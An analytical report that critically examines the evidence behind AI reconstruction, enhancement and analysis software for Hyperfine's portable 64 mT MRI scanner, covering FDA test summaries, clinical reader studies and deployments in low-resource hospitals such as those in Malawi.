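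Advanced Reconstruction processes images in small patches, so its network can't easily learn where the hippocampus belongs or how a typical ventricle looks. Hyperfine also trains the network on patches from ordinary photographs, from which it can learn edges and textures but not brain anatomy. Advanced Reconstruction is therefore less likely than a high-field synthesis model to copy a large structure from someone else's anatomy. Working in patches doesn't protect against adding or removing a small lesion, because the whole lesion can fit inside a patch.

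The k-space check is weaker than it sounds. Some errors, like the cysts in Iagaru and colleagues' experiment, leave no trace in the measurements. The software also has to allow some mismatch with the noisy data, so a faint lesion can disappear without the check catching it. The white paper describes the check only for gridding, not for the denoising that follows, which works on the image alone.

### The August 2026 tests

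Hyperfine didn't change its networks for the August 2026 version, but it retested them because the scans they process had changed. It ran the same three kinds of test as for the earlier Optive AI clearances. The table uses the FDA's summaries for Model 2, multi-direction DWI (FDA, 2025) and the August 2026 version. For Model 1, it uses a copy of the summary on Innolitics, a website that republishes FDA documents. The number of DWI sets in the December comparison comes from Innolitics' *Swoop® Portable MR Imaging® System*.

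| Clearance | Similarity test | Lesion contrast test | Comparison by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Model 1 | 157 images | 43 patients, 95 images, 316 regions | 5 radiologists, 177 images |
| May 2025, Model 2 | 205 images | 15 patients, 46 images, 464 regions | 5 radiologists, 167 images |
| December 2025, DWI only | 31 images | 12 patients, 45 images, 145 regions | 4 radiologists, 34 sets of images |
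| August 2026 | 206 images | 13 patients, 51 images, 162 regions | 5 radiologists, 152 images |

Advanced Reconstruction passed every time.

To measure similarity, Hyperfine started with finished images, including Swoop scans of 50 patients, high-field scans and images with artificial contrast. It calculated the k-space data each image would have produced, reconstructed those data with both methods, and compared the results with the starting image. Advanced Reconstruction had a lower squared error and a higher SSIM for all models and datasets, but the summary doesn't include the values.

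This test has a known right answer, so it could in principle reveal both missing and false lesions, but either kind of error barely changes an averaged score. Simulated data may also be easier to reconstruct than real measurements, as the Santa Cruz group found for other simulated portable scans. The summary doesn't make clear whether the Swoop target images had gone through Advanced Reconstruction. If they had, any false detail in them would count as correct.

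**Lesion contrast.** Annotators marked lesions on images with at least one visible abnormality, and a radiologist checked the marks. Hyperfine then measured the contrast-to-noise ratio of the lesions. This is normally the difference in brightness between a lesion and healthy white matter, divided by the noise. The ratio was at least as high with Advanced as with Linear Reconstruction in all cases, and according to the summary, the software does not unexpectedly remove lesions or reduce their contrast.

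The ratio can't fully support that conclusion, because it also rises when the noise falls. Suppose a lesion is 30 units brighter than white matter and the noise is 10 units, for a ratio of 3. If the software reduces the difference in brightness to 20 units and the noise to 6.25, the ratio rises to 3.2, although the lesion has lost a third of its contrast. With a 60% improvement in signal-to-noise ratio, a lesion could lose up to 37.5% of its contrast without lowering the contrast-to-noise ratio. The test detects fading only when contrast falls by a larger percentage than noise, so it would be more informative if Hyperfine also reported the difference in brightness by itself.

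False lesions don't lower the software's result in this test. If the annotators worked from the Advanced images, a false lesion could even improve the result, because its contrast would be higher there than in the Linear image. The version they used isn't given in the summary.

The Model 2 test was also smaller than its 464 regions suggest. They came from 58 lesions in 15 patients, because Hyperfine counted a lesion again on each slice it crossed. In the August 2026 contrast test, every patient of known age was over 60. None of the three August tests included a child known to be under two, although the FDA has cleared the scanner for newborns. The Model 1 tests in May 2025 did include infants, which is somewhat reassuring because Hyperfine reports no change to the networks since then.

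**Radiologists.** Five radiologists from outside the company compared Linear and Advanced images side by side. They rated noise, sharpness, contrast, geometric fidelity, artefacts and overall quality on a five-point scale, and also considered whether the two versions supported the same diagnosis. The median was +2, the best possible score, in every category. (The summary gives a total of 152 images, but its breakdown by scan type adds up to 146.)

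A radiologist might well notice a lesion present in only one of two adjacent images. But the summary reports only medians, which can stay the same despite occasional serious errors. If all five radiologists rated all 152 images, each category had 760 ratings, and as many as 379 could have been below +2 without changing the median. A count of how often radiologists saw a lesion in only one version would be more useful.

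Both the contrast test and the radiologists' comparison use Linear Reconstruction of the same scan as the reference. This isolates the effect of the software, but it can't show whether either image is accurate. A lesion that the scanner failed to record is absent from both images, and a bright vein that looks like a lesion may appear in both. Finding such errors requires a high-field scan of the same patient, as in the clinical reader studies.

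### What denoising can get wrong

Denoising is a narrower task than making a portable scan look like a 3 T scan, because it doesn't require changing the contrast between tissues or adding cortical folds that the scanner couldn't resolve. It still requires distinguishing a faint bright lesion from noise.

As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose software keeps any voxel brighter than its surroundings by at least three standard deviations of the noise and smooths away the rest. A 1.2-litre brain contains about 94,000 standard T1-weighted Swoop voxels, so noise alone would leave about 127 false bright spots. Raising the cutoff to 4.5 standard deviations would leave fewer than one false spot per scan, on average, but would also erase 93% of single-voxel lesions whose true contrast is three standard deviations.

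A real network does better because it also uses neighbouring voxels, but the same trade-off applies to lesions near the limit of what the scan can show. Denoising also removes the grain that warns a physician a faint spot might be noise. If the spot remains in the smoothed image, it looks more like anatomy.

In *High-resolution ultra-low-field MRI with SNRAware denoising*, Guallart-Naval, Xue and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on another denoising network for fields below 0.1 T. They conclude that such methods can greatly extend what these scanners can do, and call for rigorous clinical validation of the denoised images' diagnostic value.

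Hyperfine's claim is plausible for large structures and clearly visible lesions, but the company's published tests only weakly support it for small, faint lesions. Nobody appears to have run the stranger test on Linear and Advanced versions of the same scans, which would show whether the networks preserve the patient's fine detail.

### A new version can change the measurements

A software update can cause an acquisition shift even when the magnet, coil and patient stay the same. It may change the timing of the radio pulses, the removal of interference, the networks or the interpolation. The August 2026 update did not change the networks, but Hyperfine (2026) announced better noise correction for all scans, so images can differ after an update even if the networks are the same.

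Practical Patient Care's *Hyperfine launches Optive AI software for Swoop systems in US* quotes the neuroradiology chief of a hospital that had done more than 650 scans with the previous software. After one scan with Optive AI, she called the difference "crystal clear" and the resolution of FLAIR images markedly better. The improvement helps physicians, but a segmentation model trained on the older images has not been trained on images like these.

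An update that makes edges sharper or tissue slightly brighter can shift the borders that a segmentation model draws, and a 0.17 mm shift is enough to change measured hippocampal volume by about 10%. None of Hyperfine's three tests measures brain volumes, so an update can pass all of them and still change every patient's measured volumes.

There is little independent evidence comparing software versions. Stockbridge and colleagues compared scans before and after an upgrade, but in only two people and, judging by the version numbers, with software older than Optive AI. In a conference abstract, *Improvements in ultra-low field portable MRI and applications for Multiple Sclerosis and Stroke*, Traboulsee, Balaji and colleagues, one of whom works for Hyperfine, credit advances in reconstruction with better image quality and user satisfaction. No independent group appears to have published a study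 that uses high-field scans as the reference to compare Optive AI with earlier software.

Clinical research also uses older versions of the software. *Detection of Hemorrhagic Transformation of Cerebral Infarcts with Ultra-low Field MRI*, from May 2026, used version 8.7, and Olchanyi and colleagues used 8.8.0 for the portable diffusion scans in their 2026 study. These results may understate current image quality, but a clinic can't assume that a model tested on those versions will work equally well on the version its scanner runs.

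Before relying on measurements from a new version, a clinic or developer could scan the same volunteers shortly before and after the update. Hsu and colleagues' rescans suggest that scanning 20 volunteers would measure the average shift in hippocampal volume to within about 2 percentage points, and the shift in total grey matter to within about 0.5 points. Lesion models would need a similar check in patients, since healthy volunteers have few or no lesions.

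Hyperfine retests unchanged networks on scans from new software. Developers of segmentation and enhancement models have just as much reason to retest theirs, and they should report the software version with their results.

### Recommendations for safer reconstruction

Weak testing is common in this field. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, reviewed 263 studies of deep-learning and other accelerated methods. They found that 57 studies used human readers, and only 18 used both readers and a whole-image score on the same data. These counts may be too low, because the reviewers identified the scores mainly from titles and abstracts. All the studies that stated a field strength used 1.5, 3 or 7 T, so the review provides little direct evidence about performance at 64 mT.

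Whole-image scores can miss small lesions at any field strength, however, and Mai and colleagues calculate that erasing a 100 mm³ stroke would typically change PSNR by only about 0.03 decibels. They make five recommendations, which Hyperfine's August 2026 tests meet only in part:

| Recommendation | Hyperfine's August 2026 tests |
|---|---|
| Measure small areas or diagnostic tasks as well as whole images | Partly: contrast of visible lesions |
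| Compare image scores with readers' judgements on the same data | No such comparison reported |
| Include tests that work without a perfect reference image | Yes: lesion contrast and radiologists' ratings |
| Treat performance under acquisition shift as a main result | Partly: unchanged networks tested on scans from new software |
| Test specifically for invented detail | No such test reported |

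The review also recommends test data that include the diseases whose signs a method might erase from an image. Hyperfine does comparatively well here because its test scans include acute strokes and several kinds of haemorrhage. None of the public datasets named in the 263 studies was designed to cover either.

Outside researchers can't easily fill the remaining gaps. Mai and colleagues write that commercial scanners typically export only processed images, but the most direct checks for invented detail need the raw k-space data. They consider independent auditing impossible without those data.

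Hyperfine could run such a check itself. It could calculate the signal that a small artificial lesion would produce, add it to the k-space data from a real scan, and see whether the lesion appears in the reconstructed image. Repeating this with different lesions would show the sizes and brightnesses at which the software starts to erase them. Scans of people whose 3 T images show no lesions would show how often the software creates false ones.

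A clinic can do a simpler check without raw data by scanning the patient twice. A false spot caused by random noise is unlikely to appear in the same place both times. But a vein that resembles a lesion probably will, so a repeated finding may still need a high-field scan.

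## Emergency departments and neurology offices

Two studies from 2026 compared physicians' readings of portable and high-field scans of the same patients, one in neurology offices and the other in emergency departments. There is much less evidence about software that reads the same images.

### NEURO PMR

The NEURO PMR study enrolled 125 patients at two neurology practices, the Dent Neurologic Institute in New York State and Texas Neurology in Dallas. They had common outpatient problems such as headache, dementia, multiple sclerosis and tumours under surveillance. Mechtler reports in *Brain Imaging in the Neurology Clinic* that each patient had a Swoop scan and a conventional scan within 48 hours. Hyperfine (2025) reported in August that every patient so far had been scanned on the newer Swoop with Optive AI.

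For 92% of patients, blinded independent neuroradiologists reached the same conclusion from both scanners about whether the brain contained any abnormality, according to NeuroNews' *NEURO PMR study demonstrates portable MRI system’s diagnostic value*. With 125 patients, the 95% confidence interval is about 86 to 96%.

Neither the abstract nor the NeuroNews report gives sensitivity or lists the missed findings. The 92% agreement means that the readings disagreed in ten of the 125 patients, which is compatible with very different error rates. If 60 patients had an abnormality, for example, ten misses would mean 83% sensitivity and 100% specificity, while ten false alarms would mean 100% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Some of the disagreements may also have nothing to do with the scanner, since two neuroradiologists don't always agree about the same 3 T image.

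Comparing scans only as normal or abnormal can also hide a missed finding. If a patient's known tumour is visible on both scans but a new 4 mm growth appears only on the 3 T scan, both readings are "abnormal" and count as agreement.

In a second review, a neurologist and a neuroimager looked at the paired scans together, unblinded and with the patient's history, and agreement rose to 98%. This is weaker evidence, because someone who has seen a lesion at 3 T knows where to look on the portable scan and may accept a faint smudge they would otherwise have ignored. They can also dismiss a bright artefact because it doesn't appear on the 3 T scan. The second review therefore gives an upper limit on what a physician could find with the portable scan alone.

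The clinical history is a fairer aid, because a clinic would have it. But the second review added both the history and the other scan, and it also changed the readers, so it is unclear which of these changes resolved seven or eight of the ten disagreements. AuntMinnie reports the 98% as agreement "when clinical information was included", which suggests that the history alone had this effect. A blinded reading of the portable scans with the history would measure the history's effect.

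The abstract names no funder, but the study has close ties to Hyperfine. Mechtler, the principal investigator, is a paid consultant for the company and works at an institute that has received research support from it. Two other authors are consultants, and another is an employee who owns stock.

### Strokes in the emergency department

In *Enhanced Detection of Acute Ischemic Stroke With Low-Field MRI*, Sorby-Adams, Pinter and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 95 people with suspected stroke at three hospitals, excluding anyone with bleeding in the brain. They combined patients from ACTION PMR, an earlier study at several emergency departments, with patients from Yale. Conventional MRI at 1.5 to 3 T, the reference standard, confirmed a stroke in 62. The other 33 had stroke mimics, which are other conditions with similar symptoms.

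The study's main purpose was to improve diffusion-weighted imaging. The Swoop's standard scan measured how freely water moves only from front to back. Healthy white matter can look like a fresh stroke on this scan, because water moves less freely across its fibres, as it does in a stroke. The fraction of the signal left after diffusion weighting is e^(−bD), where the weighting strength b is 900 s/mm² and D describes how freely water moves in the measured direction. In an invented example, D is 0.0004 mm²/s in every direction in a stroke, while in a healthy fibre tract it is 0.0004 across the fibres and 0.0014 along them. A scan that measures only across the fibres leaves 70% of the signal in both, so they look the same. Averaging D over three perpendicular directions leaves 70% in the stroke but only 52% in the tract.

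| | One direction | Three directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for stroke (95% CI) | 78% (65–88%) | 95% (72–100%) |
| Specificity (95% CI) | 97% (83–100%) | 100% (69–100%) |
| Smallest stroke detected | 0.20 ml | 0.15 ml |
| Volume that best separated detected from missed strokes | 0.6 ml | 0.4 ml |
| Sensitivity for strokes over 1 ml | 70% | 100% |

The improvement is plausible, but the study is too small to show how large it is. The percentages imply that readers found 43 of 55 strokes with one direction and 19 of 20 with three. Only 20 patients had both kinds of scan. Only one patient with a mimic was scanned on Model 2, so its specificity is almost untested. The 70% for strokes over 1 ml is puzzling, because the paper elsewhere describes strokes of that size as reliably present on one-direction images.

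The abstract calls the 78% and 95% "positive predictive value", as does Hall (2026) in *Can Multidirectional DWI Improve Low-Field MRI Detection of Acute Ischemic Stroke?*, but the results section reports them as sensitivities. The difference matters to a physician because, with one-direction DWI, 43 of 44 positive scans were correct, but 12 of the 42 negative scans were of people who had had a stroke.

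The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the smallest detected lesion, a volume of 0.15 ml and a maximum diameter of 2.8 mm, and Shryock (2026), in *Portable MRI shows promise for detecting strokes in emergency settings, study finds*, repeats both. A lesion no more than 2.8 mm across in any direction has a volume of at most about 0.01 ml, and a round lesion of 0.15 ml is 6.6 mm across. The larger size fits other studies much better. A pilot at a European stroke centre, *Portable ultra-low-field MRI in acute stroke care* (2025), had a sensitivity of 67%, and every stroke its readers missed was smaller than 6 mm.

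Two experienced physicians read all the images, and the paper doesn't mention blinding them to the conventional scans. If they knew what those scans showed, the sensitivities have the same weakness as NEURO PMR's 98%. The paper gives the scanners' hardware versions but not their software versions. However, the team took the Model 1 scans before September 2024, so they predate Optive AI.

Public and charitable grants, mainly from the US National Institutes of Health, paid for the work. Hyperfine supplied the scanners, and two authors work there. According to the disclosures, the company had no part in the study's design, but the contributions list credits one of the two with helping to design it.

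Borkar, Jeggari and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Field and Portable MRI for Acute Ischemic Stroke*, reviewed 11 studies at fields up to 0.55 T and rated nine of them at high risk of bias. They recommend using low-field MRI in many settings to confirm a stroke but not to rule one out. Some physicians already rely on clear scans. A Hyperfine announcement describes an outpatient neurosurgery centre that used clear Swoop scans to support sending patients home the same day after procedures on blood vessels. A clear scan is reasonable evidence against a large new stroke, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

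Speed is the best-supported advantage of portable MRI in the emergency department. In *PRIME* (2026), a trial that randomised 100 emergency patients, the median wait from order to scan was 1.3 hours for portable MRI and 7.8 hours for conventional MRI. Neuroradiologists judged 94% of the portable scans adequate for diagnosis. The trial's estimate that portable MRI could shorten a stay by about six hours is only a projection, because patients in the portable group also had a conventional scan.

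### BrainInsight

Hyperfine's BrainInsight software outlines the brain and its lateral ventricles on Swoop images, calculates their volumes, and measures midline shift, the distance by which swelling or bleeding has pushed the brain's centre line to one side. The FDA first cleared it in January 2021 for T1- and T2-weighted images, according to Innolitics' *K202414* (2021). A clearance in December 2022 added FLAIR and fast T2-weighted scans, and extended the ventricle and midline measurements to children aged two and up. The software runs in the cloud and returns results in about seven minutes, and a physician has to review them.

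Hyperfine trained BrainInsight on Swoop scans from several sites, with outlines drawn by experts, rather than transferring a model trained on high-field scans. The separate test set included strokes, haemorrhages, tumours and hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the ventricles). Innolitics' *K223268* (2022), which reproduces the FDA summary, doesn't give the number of test scans. The table compares the software and the individual experts with a consensus of the experts' outlines. Its ranges cover the left and right ventricles.

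| Scan | Midline shift error, software | Ventricle Dice, software | Ventricle Dice, experts | Ventricle volume difference, software | Ventricle volume difference, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted | 1.01 mm | 0.83–0.85 | 0.90 | 25–26% | 9–11% |
| T2-weighted | 0.80 mm | 0.82–0.84 | 0.87–0.88 | 26–27% | 20–21% |
| Fast T2-weighted | 0.89 mm | 0.86 | 0.91–0.92 | 23–26% | 13–17% |
| FLAIR | 0.75 mm | 0.88–0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 9–11% | 7–8% |

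The software measures midline shift well. An error of 1 mm hardly matters for a shift of 10 mm, but it could hide a change from 3 to 4 mm between two scans. The ventricle volumes are much less accurate, except on FLAIR. On T1-weighted scans, the software's volumes differed from the consensus more than twice as much as the experts' volumes did.

BrainInsight still met Hyperfine's acceptance criterion, which required that it disagree with the experts no more than the average expert did. On T1-weighted scans, for instance, the discrepancy for the left ventricle was 0.17 for the software and 0.18 for the average expert. The table's comparison puts the software at a disadvantage, because each expert's own outline went into the consensus. Which comparison is more relevant depends on the use. An error of 25% may be acceptable for spotting badly enlarged ventricles, but it could be too large for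 checking whether they have grown since last week, unless the error is the same on both scans.

The experts drew their outlines on the portable images, so the test doesn't show whether the volumes match those from a high-field scan. All the test images came from versions 8.3 and 8.4 of the Swoop's software, and nobody appears to have published a test of BrainInsight on Optive AI images. BrainInsight's latest clearance seems to be the one from December 2022, and it's unclear whether Hyperfine still offers the product.

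*PRIME*, a newer study, compared brain volumes from portable and conventional MRI in 55 emergency patients who had both scans. The correlation was above 0.82 for all 15 structures measured. The abstract doesn't report bias.

### Stroke and haemorrhage software

No one appears to have published a test of a stroke or haemorrhage detector on real 64 mT scans. BrainInsight's test set included both conditions, but the software only measures their effects on the ventricles and midline. Sorby-Adams and colleagues relied on physicians to find strokes, and used SynthSR and SynthSeg to outline regions of normal tissue and compare how uniform the signal was in them.

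Developers of current stroke models work with much finer scans than the Swoop produces. *ISLA* (2026) compares its segmentation model with three others on diffusion scans, mostly from 1.5 T scanners, with voxels of about 1 × 1 mm within a slice. The Swoop's standard diffusion voxels measure 2.4 × 2.4 mm within a slice, nearly six times the area.

The closest experiments enhance low-field stroke images before analyzing them, and at least one used a considerably stronger magnet than portable scanners have. In *Detection and Quantification of Acute Ischemic Lesions* (2024), Bian, Wang and colleagues built a network that turns 0.23 T scans into synthetic 3 T images. They pretrained it on 966 public MRI datasets, fine-tuned it on 59 pairs of scans and tested it on 42 more. Sensitivity for the number of lesions rose from 84.5% on the original scans to 94.4% on the synthetic ones. Lesion volumes,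 measured with commercial stroke software, correlated at 0.78 with those from real 3 T scans.

Bian and colleagues don't report specificity or the number of false lesions. A network that added bright spots where strokes are common could also raise sensitivity, so their result doesn't show that the synthetic images are safer to read. Their scanner's 0.23 T field is also 3.6 times as strong as the Swoop's.

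*DGCD-3D* (2026) describes a diffusion model tested on a much larger collection, 974 pairs of low- and high-field scans taken on average 18.5 minutes apart. Enhancement raised the rank correlation with high-field stroke assessments slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Borkar and colleagues describe an emergency study at 0.23 T that also had 974 patients, so these scans may come from that scanner too. Six radiologists judged whether the images looked authentic, with a "confusion rate" of 51.6%. If this means that they mistook about half of the enhanced images for real ones, the images look realistic but could still be inaccurate.

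### Why a good reader study doesn't validate a model

Reader studies such as NEURO PMR show that the portable images contain enough information for a trained physician to reach the right conclusion in most patients. A model trained on high-field scans may not use that information the same way. In the multiple sclerosis studies, for instance, MIMoSA marked veins as lesions.

The one-direction diffusion scan would probably cause a similar problem. A physician can recognise a bright band as normal when it appears on both sides of the brain along a known fibre tract. Conventional diffusion images average several directions, so healthy tracts rarely look this bright in them, and a stroke model trained on those images might label the bright tracts as strokes. Three-direction scans should reduce this error, but nobody appears to have tested a stroke model on either kind of Swoop scan.

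Physicians also adapt to a new scanner. AuntMinnie's *Portable, ultralow-field MRI improves stroke diagnosis* describes an earlier analysis of 66 ACTION PMR patients, in which three radiologists with more than ten years' experience of stroke MRI trained to read low-field images before assessing the scans. A high-field model run unchanged on the same scans has had no equivalent training.

Researchers could use the paired scans from these studies for the missing test. They could run a stroke model on the portable images, use the high-field scans as the reference, and report how many strokes it misses at each size and how many false lesions it marks in each patient. The 33 patients with stroke mimics would be especially useful, because any fresh stroke the model marked in them would be a false positive.

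## Hospitals with few radiologists

Specialists read the scans in the studies from neurology offices and emergency departments, but many of the hospitals that most need a portable scanner have few specialists. *Portable neuroimaging and AI* notes that many countries in Africa and Latin America have fewer than three radiologists per 100,000 people outside the major cities. Malawi has roughly one radiologist for every 7 million people, compared with one for every 14,471 in the United Kingdom, according to Chetcuti and Chilungulo's *Case-based review of low-field MRI in resource-constrained settings* (2025). Software that enhances or reads scans might fill some of this gap, but a hospital without a specialist has nobody to catch the software's mistakes.

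### Planning surgery for infant hydrocephalus

About 180,000 infants in sub-Saharan Africa develop hydrocephalus each year. To plan an operation, a surgeon needs to know where the fluid is and how many separate compartments hold it. A low-field scanner can show this easily because fluid gives the strongest signal in the head and the surgeon rarely has to tell grey matter from white.

*Assessing the utility of low resolution brain imaging* (Harper, Cherukuri and colleagues, 2021) tested how poor an image can be before surgeons reject it, and whether deep learning helps. No large collection of low-field scans of this disease existed, so the researchers simulated poor images from CT (X-ray) scans of 90 infants at a children's hospital in Uganda, using one slice per infant. They degraded ten of the slices by lowering the resolution, adding noise and reducing the contrast between brain and fluid.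 They used the other 80 to train 14 networks, each for one level of degradation, and produced 140 enhanced images.

Three paediatric neurosurgeons with experience in poorer countries judged the images in two rounds. In the first, they picked any images that would be useful for planning treatment from sets of four, without knowing that each set included an enhanced image. In the second, they compared each enhanced image with the undegraded original and decided whether its errors were acceptable or would change the treatment.

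The ratio of brain-fluid contrast to noise predicted well which degraded images the surgeons would find useful. In real scans of one volunteer, Harper and colleagues measured a ratio of 4 at 0.05 T, with 2 × 2 × 4 mm voxels, and 13 at 3 T. Their model predicted that surgeons would almost certainly find both images useful. The evidence is weak because it comes from one volunteer, but it suggests that surgeons could often plan this operation from an unenhanced portable scan.

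The enhanced images did well only until the surgeons saw the originals:

| Surgeons' verdict on enhanced images | 128 × 128 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Useful, before seeing the original | 100% | 97% |
| Useful, after seeing it | 39% | 25% |
| Surgeons disagreed, after seeing it | 46% | 65% |
| Misleading, according to all three | 16% | 10% |

Harper and colleagues write that 75% of the images that looked useful were uncertain or misleading. That figure matches only the smaller images, and the average for both sizes is about 68%. The surgeons disagreed on most of these images. All three rejected about 13%, which is the more reliable result. A surgeon who had only the enhanced image would have had no reason to distrust it.

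Enhancement was also riskier for poorer images, which seemed to need it most. Even when a 128 × 128 image had a 75% chance of being useful without enhancement, enhancing it carried a 14% risk of a misleading result. Harper and colleagues found no level of quality at which the original was probably useless but the enhanced version was safe.

These networks are from 2021 and were trained on few examples, so a current model might make fewer errors. But the simulation left out the distortion of a real low-field scan, which would make the task harder. The main argument doesn't depend on the network, because hydrocephalus arranges fluid differently in each infant, which makes other infants' scans a poor guide to what is missing from a given infant's scan. In its stranger test, the Santa Cruz group found a similar problem in a newer diffusion model.

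The cause of the fluid can matter as much as its position. Groteklaes, Dresbach and colleagues (2025), in *Case Report*, scanned two newborns with hydrocephalus on a portable scanner at a German university hospital and found a tumour in the lower back of the skull. Harper and colleagues' training images all came from infants whose hydrocephalus had followed an infection, so the training images for a network like theirs would have included no such tumour.

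### Epilepsy on a 0.36 T scanner

Low-field machines make up about 77.6% of the MRI scanners in Nigeria, according to Kravchenko and colleagues. In *Evaluation of epilepsy lesion visualisation enhancement in low-field MRI* (2024), Figini, Lin and colleagues in London, Ibadan and Ilorin tested whether enhancement could help radiologists who use such machines find the lesions that cause epilepsy. They used scans of 12 patients aged 5 to 18 from a 0.36 T scanner, which has more than five times the Swoop's field strength. Each patient also had a 1.5 T scan, and nine had lesions.

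Image quality transfer is a form of high-field synthesis. Its network learned from high-field scans of healthy people and artificially degraded copies of those scans. It estimates the detail lost between thick slices and strengthens the contrast between tissues.

Seven radiologists scored the images from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear) without knowing which scanner had produced them. In the first experiment, each radiologist saw only one version of each patient's scans. The table shows how the average scores for enhanced images differed from those for the original 0.36 T images.

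| Feature | T1-weighted | T2-weighted | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between grey and white matter | +26% | +17% | −12% |
| Definition of lesions | −34% | −19% | −8% |

Healthy tissue became clearer on two of the three kinds of scan and lesions became harder to see on all three, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

In a second experiment, the radiologists saw the original, enhanced and 1.5 T images side by side. On T1-weighted and FLAIR scans, lesion scores were 3% higher for the enhanced images than for the originals. Figini and colleagues suggest that readers are less confident when they see an unfamiliar kind of image by itself. But the 1.5 T scan also showed the readers where the lesions were, and a hospital with only a low-field scanner wouldn't have that help. The first experiment is closer to how such a hospital would use the software. A fairer version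 of the second would show only the original and enhanced images.

The readers' experience mattered too. Two were specialists who mostly read high-field scans of children, and five were general radiologists who mostly read low-field scans. Even when they saw the two versions side by side, the general radiologists found lesions less clear on the enhanced images than on the originals. Figini and colleagues propose training such readers to use the enhanced images. That might help, but these radiologists also know best what a low-field scan can show, so their preference for the originals deserves some weight.

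In one patient, enhancement made the cortex look too thick on the T1-weighted image. This is a serious error in epilepsy, because thickened cortex can indicate focal cortical dysplasia, a malformation that surgeons can sometimes remove. The researchers considered adding abnormal brains to the training data but warn that this could make the network add abnormalities that aren't there.

The study can't show how often enhancement hides or adds a lesion. Readers could see most abnormalities on every version, so the researchers didn't count detections. The review *AI in epilepsy neuroimaging* calls deep-learning enhancement of low-field scans promising and potentially "transformative" for epilepsy diagnosis, but Figini and colleagues' results don't yet support that claim for lesions.

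### Portable scanning in Malawi

In 2021, Queen Elizabeth Central Hospital in Blantyre became the first hospital in sub-Saharan Africa to install a Swoop. Staff with no MRI background can run it after one day of training. Getting the images read is harder. The scanner sends them to the cloud for a radiologist elsewhere to read, and an unstable internet connection can force the operator to restart a scan. When uploads failed early on, staff emailed screenshots of the scanner's iPad to a radiologist for a preliminary report.

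Chetcuti and Chilungulo describe 31 children and infants whom the hospital scanned for clinical reasons between March 2022 and October 2024. Thirteen had no significant abnormality. The others had conditions such as abscesses, tumours and enlarged ventricles. One scan changed the suspected diagnosis of a four-year-old who had remained in a coma after treatment for cerebral malaria. It showed long-standing shrinkage of one temporal lobe and a narrowed artery, which suggested a diagnosis other than malaria. It also showed no abscess that would have needed urgent surgery.

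The radiologist who reported the scans rated their quality good to excellent and was highly confident in the diagnoses. But without high-field scans of the same children, nobody can tell how many abnormalities the portable scans missed. Chetcuti and Chilungulo also don't report how long doctors waited for results.

A larger project at Zomba Central Hospital, also in Malawi, scanned infants at 3 and 12 months for research. *Feasibility, image quality, and analytic usability of mobile 64 mT ultra-low-field MRI* (Vokhiwa, Chetcuti and colleagues, 2026) reports 654 completed sessions. Technicians, nurses, child development assessors and a scientist ran the project locally after three days of training. Radiologists reviewed 426 sessions, considered 93% good enough to assess, and recommended follow-up for seven (1.6%).

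The Zomba project used software to measure brain volumes, but not to look for disease. Two sets of programs measured the same infants, and one enhanced the scans with GAMBAS first. At 12 months, the cerebellar volumes from the two sets had a correlation of 0.78 but an absolute-agreement ICC of only 0.41. A clinic that took its cutoff for a small cerebellum from one set could therefore misclassify many infants measured with the other. The radiologists didn't check the segmentations, so the study doesn't show which volumes were more accurate.

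Cheaper hardware can require more expertise. *In-vivo imaging with a low-cost MRI scanner and cloud data processing* (2025) describes a low-field scanner that a team built at a university in Mbarara, Uganda, in 2023. The first version had no graphical interface, and operators controlled it with scripts and typed commands.

None of these hospitals reported using software to read scans for disease. Chetcuti and Chilungulo call for scanners with built-in detection of abnormalities, designed for the questions clinics in poorer countries need to answer, and for better connections to remote radiologists. As an example of existing work, they cite Sorby-Adams and colleagues' Alzheimer's study, which measured volumes in the brain but did not diagnose patients.

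### How a triage tool could help or harm

Chetcuti and Chilungulo see a particular need for portable MRI in small clinics far from a main hospital. Clinicians there rely mostly on a physical examination to decide whether to transfer a patient. The journey can be long and unsafe, and the family often has to pay for it. A portable scanner could show which patients need urgent surgery and which would gain nothing from the trip.

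Suppose software sorts these scans into "refer" and "no urgent finding". I assume that every scan is usable and that the software refers 90% of the patients who have a finding. I compare two versions, one that correctly labels 98% of the patients without a finding as "no urgent finding" and one that does so for 90%. The first version matches the pooled results for physicians in Lockwood and Barrett's review, which is a generous assumption for software that nobody has tested.

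The results depend heavily on how common the findings are. The table gives numbers for 1,000 patients, using the 1.6% follow-up rate from Zomba for screening and 58% for sick children, since 18 of the 31 in Blantyre had an abnormality.

| Patients | Specificity | Findings caught | Findings missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | All-clears that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants at screening | 98% | 14 | 2 | 20 | 42% | 1 in 600 |
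| Infants at screening | 90% | 14 | 2 | 98 | 13% | 1 in 550 |
| Sick children | 98% | 522 | 58 | 8 | 98% | 1 in 8 |
| Sick children | 90% | 522 | 58 | 42 | 93% | 1 in 8 |

In screening, most positive results are false even if the software is as accurate as a physician. Among sick children, a positive result is nearly always right, but one in eight negative results is wrong. A developer could quote the same sensitivity and specificity to both clinics, and neither clinic could tell from those figures alone how often a result would be wrong.

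The case for using such a tool is that a clinic without a scanner would probably find few of the 14 infants. A remote radiologist who checked only the alarms would read 34 scans instead of 1,000 and could dismiss most of the 20 false alarms. That is a large reduction in work for a country with one radiologist per 7 million people.

However, the remote radiologist would never see the missed findings, and a clinic would struggle to notice if they became more common. If a scanner update reduced specificity from 98% to 90%, the number of alarms per 1,000 scans would rise from 34 to about 113, and someone would probably complain. But if the update reduced sensitivity from 90% to 50%, the number would fall only to 28. Zomba typically scanned seven infants a week, and a clinic working at that pace would need nearly three years to scan 1,000. It would have little chance of noticing six fewer alarms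 in that time. Even if a radiologist then rechecked 100 of the all-clear scans at random, the chance of finding any of the eight missed cases would be only about 58%.

A wrong all-clear can also leave a patient worse off than no scan. If a nurse would have referred a child because of an enlarging head, but the software finds nothing and the child goes home, the scan has delayed treatment. A clinic could prevent this by using the software only to add referrals, never to cancel one that a clinician has already decided on. The software could then no longer spare families an unnecessary journey, one of the benefits Chetcuti and Chilungulo hope for, but that seems a reasonable trade-off until someone has measured how often the all-clears are wrong.

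If the software enhances scans before sorting them, the remote radiologist should receive the originals too, or both could miss the same erased lesion.

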